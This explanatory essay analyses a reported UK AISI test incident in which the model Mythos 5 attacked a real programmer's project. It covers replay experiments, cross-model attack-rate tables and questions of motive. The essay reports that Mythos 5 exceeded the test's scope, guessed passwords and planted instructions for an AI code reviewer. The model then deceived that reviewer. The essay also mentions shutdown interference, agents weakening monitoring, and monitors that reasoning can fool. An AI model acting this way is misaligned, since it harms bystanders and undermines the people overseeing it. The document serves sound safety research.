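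The test's design partly explains the behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes AISI's admission that its choices had "to some degree" enabled it. In some challenges, the instructions had mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. An agent has more reason than usual to look for other routes when the only permitted one cannot work, so the behaviour is less surprising, but this doesn't show which of the three accounts is right.

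### Replaying the incident

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tried to separate these accounts. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. They first replaced misleading terms such as "personas" with neutral ones such as "people". They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the model was on the live internet, that the programmer's account was older than the exercise, that the account's connection with the exercise was a coincidence, and that an attack would affect real people.

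From each edited summary, the researchers either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the programmer and the limits of the exercise. Another program simulated the outside world's responses, so the replays could not harm anyone. The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because of an honest mistake, it should have stopped once it had the facts. With about four clarifications, it began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked just as often as before, and with all 16 clarifications it continued in every replay. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing.)

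Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. They rightly stress those three, but the other 22 are also informative. One of the 16 earlier clarifications had said that the programmer was out of scope and made no difference, but the direct prohibition stopped most of the attacks. A model whose goal was to get the flag by any means would have ignored the prohibition, much as a model determined to survive would have ignored the clarified shutdown instruction.

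One weakness of the replays is that the edited summary still contained the model's list of next steps, which included the attack. Mythos 5 therefore received both facts that counted against the attack and a plan to carry it out. A tendency to follow its earlier plans could explain why the attack rate stayed constant, whatever the model believed about the programmer. Replays that kept the clarifications but removed the plan would test this.

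The model's answers also may not reveal the belief that guided its actions. A direct question about harm makes the model consider harm, which it may not do while working. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking replays contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may have had no view on the matter. AISI suggests that training a model to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but says testing this would require details of the training.

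Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. The seventh, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the researchers asked only whether the programmer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

### Did the goal shape the belief?

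AISI favours the third account, which it calls motivated reasoning. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the programmer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the programmer was not. Most often, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the testers had planted the project, but plenty of human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes treated the year, 2026, as a sign that the whole world was synthetic, although Anthropic had released the model that June.

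Bayes' rule shows that the file should have counted for little. Mythos 5 had found the project by searching GitHub for words related to the exercise. Suppose that one in a thousand projects found this way is a plant, and that a plant is ten times as likely as a genuine project to contain such a file. Finding the file then raises the probability of a plant to only about 1%. AISI considers the file no help in telling the two possibilities apart, in which case it should not have changed the probability at all.

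The researchers listed 15 types of invalid reason and found that Mythos 5 gave them more often than any other model tested, including less capable models from Anthropic. Every invalid reason they saw supported the conclusion that the programmer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because bad arguments are less necessary when a model's answer is correct. A model that has made an honest mistake will also defend it with bad arguments, all supporting the same conclusion.

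In a better test, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the programmer after every turn in the 25 replays with all the clarifications. The longer it had spent on the attack, the more often it answered that the programmer was simulated and that attacking would help with its task. It had learned little in the meantime that justified this change. Another model reviewed the results of Mythos 5's actions and judged that they counted against a connection between the programmer and the exercise in 18 replays, were neutral in 6 and supported a connection in only 1.

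We would expect this drift from motivated reasoning or from a tendency to keep a text consistent, but not from an honest mistake. After the agent has treated the programmer as a target for many turns, the most natural continuation is one in which the programmer is a legitimate target, even if the agent has no desire for the flag. AISI thinks the bias probably favours completing assigned tasks, but says this is difficult to analyse.

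Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Their false belief therefore came from what they were told, whereas Mythos 5 in the AISI test had largely arrived at its own. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic found a bias towards treating targets as simulated in these four incidents too. Being told at the start that the environment is simulated does not explain why a model goes on believing it when the evidence changes.

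### Better training or better guessing

AISI also tested whether the behaviour was specific to this incident. It built 100 simulated security exercises in which the model had already made many failed attempts, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The table also shows the main type of reason each model gave in its written reasoning for not completing an attack.

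| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

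The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs hit a limit on length before they were finished.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's findings. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic likewise found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models it compared, and newer models much less aggressive. Anthropic also examined eight other runs from the test. Mythos 5 had repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password in six of them and had tried to plant instructions for an AI code reviewer in five, so the worst run was part of a pattern. XenoSpectrum also reports that models attacked less if they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun.

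The two organisations differ on why the newer models behaved better. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed. AISI says it can't distinguish that effect from a growing ability to recognise tests. The possibility of being in an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the reasoning of the newer Anthropic models. The theorem on test-dependent behaviour describes this difficulty in telling the two explanations apart, which here affects the practical question of which models to trust.

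A low attack rate is weaker evidence than it seems if the model suspects a test in most runs. Suppose a model never attacks in 300 runs but suspects a test in 270 of them. Only the other 30 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Even if it attacked 10% of the time in such cases, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing no attacks in those 30 runs. To choose between the two explanations, investigators need either scenarios that the newer models can't recognise as tests or enough runs in which the models don't suspect one. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the published rates don't establish it.

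In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. An agent that attacks only when it correctly believes that no one can be hurt might be harmless in real use, so the 32% may overstate the danger. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a higher rate of attacks by GPT-6 Astra than by the two earlier OpenAI models, but those models also stated less often that their surroundings were fake.

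AISI recommends counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, because models also say so when it is false. OpenAI found signs of this belief in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Mythos 5 also believed it was in a simulation, but the programmer affected by its actions was real.

### What one episode can establish

In the 1970s, psychologists who taught sign language to apes faced similar questions. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or named the water and then the bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many signs that had looked spontaneous were imitations of what Nim's teachers had just signed.

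In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at AISI, argued that research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals was repeating the mistakes of the ape studies. They said it relied too much on anecdotes, often had no control condition, and described behaviour in terms of human motives without a clear theory of what would count as evidence for them. Palisade's first results illustrate the problem. o3 interfered with a shutdown in seven of 100 runs, which showed that it could do so but did little to explain why. The reason became clearer only when Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran the same test without the conflict between instructions.

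AISI's replays address much of this criticism. They compare several models across many versions of one situation, and the broader evaluation checks whether the behaviour appears elsewhere. But Opus 5, one of the models under test, also classified what the models had done. The researchers also acknowledge relying heavily on the models' answers and written reasoning, which may not accurately explain why the models acted as they did.

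Even a controlled experiment may not be enough to establish a motive. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explain why in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrowing a scale that biologists use for deception in animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. Only a poker player, who bluffs because of what an opponent will think, needs a belief about someone else's mind.

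A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, could belong to either of the last two kinds. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably learned a habit.

The same test gives a fairly clear result for part of the AISI incident. When a reviewer objected to Mythos 5's change, the model revised its story and pretended to correct the code. It adapted to what the reviewer now believed, which is good evidence of tactical deception. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The test doesn't show whom the model thought it was deceiving. If the model took the reviewer for a character in the exercise, its deception was more like the poker player's bluff.

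This sort of doubt is harder to remove with a language model than with a dog. Hiding a dog's food changes little besides what the dog knows about the food, but adding a sentence to a prompt may change a model's information, its role and its idea of what the user wants at the same time. A model readily plays whatever role its prompt suggests, and the prompt in the AISI test cast it as a competitor in a hacking contest. Smith and his colleagues also show that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts an earlier one may still be honest.

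Observers also know much more about what animals want than about what language models want. A dog needs food, gets tired and keeps roughly the same desires from one day to the next. Dennett relied on such facts when making guesses about unfamiliar creatures. A language model has no comparable needs, and two copies given different prompts may pursue quite different aims. Investigators can partly compensate by testing the same model in hundreds of related situations, which nobody can do with a dog. The paper recommends such tests and names Rajamanoharan and Nanda's work as an example to follow.

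### When the motive matters

People who have to prevent the next incident may reply that a harmful act matters whatever its motive. The programmer would have been no better off if Mythos 5 had sincerely believed that the programmer didn't exist. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, for reasons the company could not fully explain. A company in that position should restrict its agents and restore the monitoring at once, without waiting to work out the agents' goals.

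This reply is correct about containment, which works the same way against a mistaken agent and a ruthless one, but it doesn't help predict what a model will do outside containment. In AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had an attack rate of zero. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not completing an attack, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. If those reasons are genuine, GPT-5.5 is more likely than Opus 5.5 to attack when the obstacles are removed. AISI similarly warns that models like GPT-5.5 could attack more often where attacks are easier to carry out.

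The motive also determines which fix will work. If a model interferes with a shutdown because its instructions conflict, the developer can state which one takes priority, and this was enough for several models. If a model attacks someone because it has the wrong facts, the developer can correct them. Correcting the facts failed with Mythos 5, so a developer who had attributed the attack to wrong facts and changed nothing else would have left the problem in place.

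A direct prohibition worked better, but people can only prohibit harms they have thought of. If AISI is right that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, a rule that protects programmers will not protect other people whose interests conflict with the task. Developers would then have to change the training. They would also have to change the monitoring, because a monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can miss harm that the reasoning excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the attack in one of the company's incidents for this reason. A monitor could instead check independently whether the target was real.
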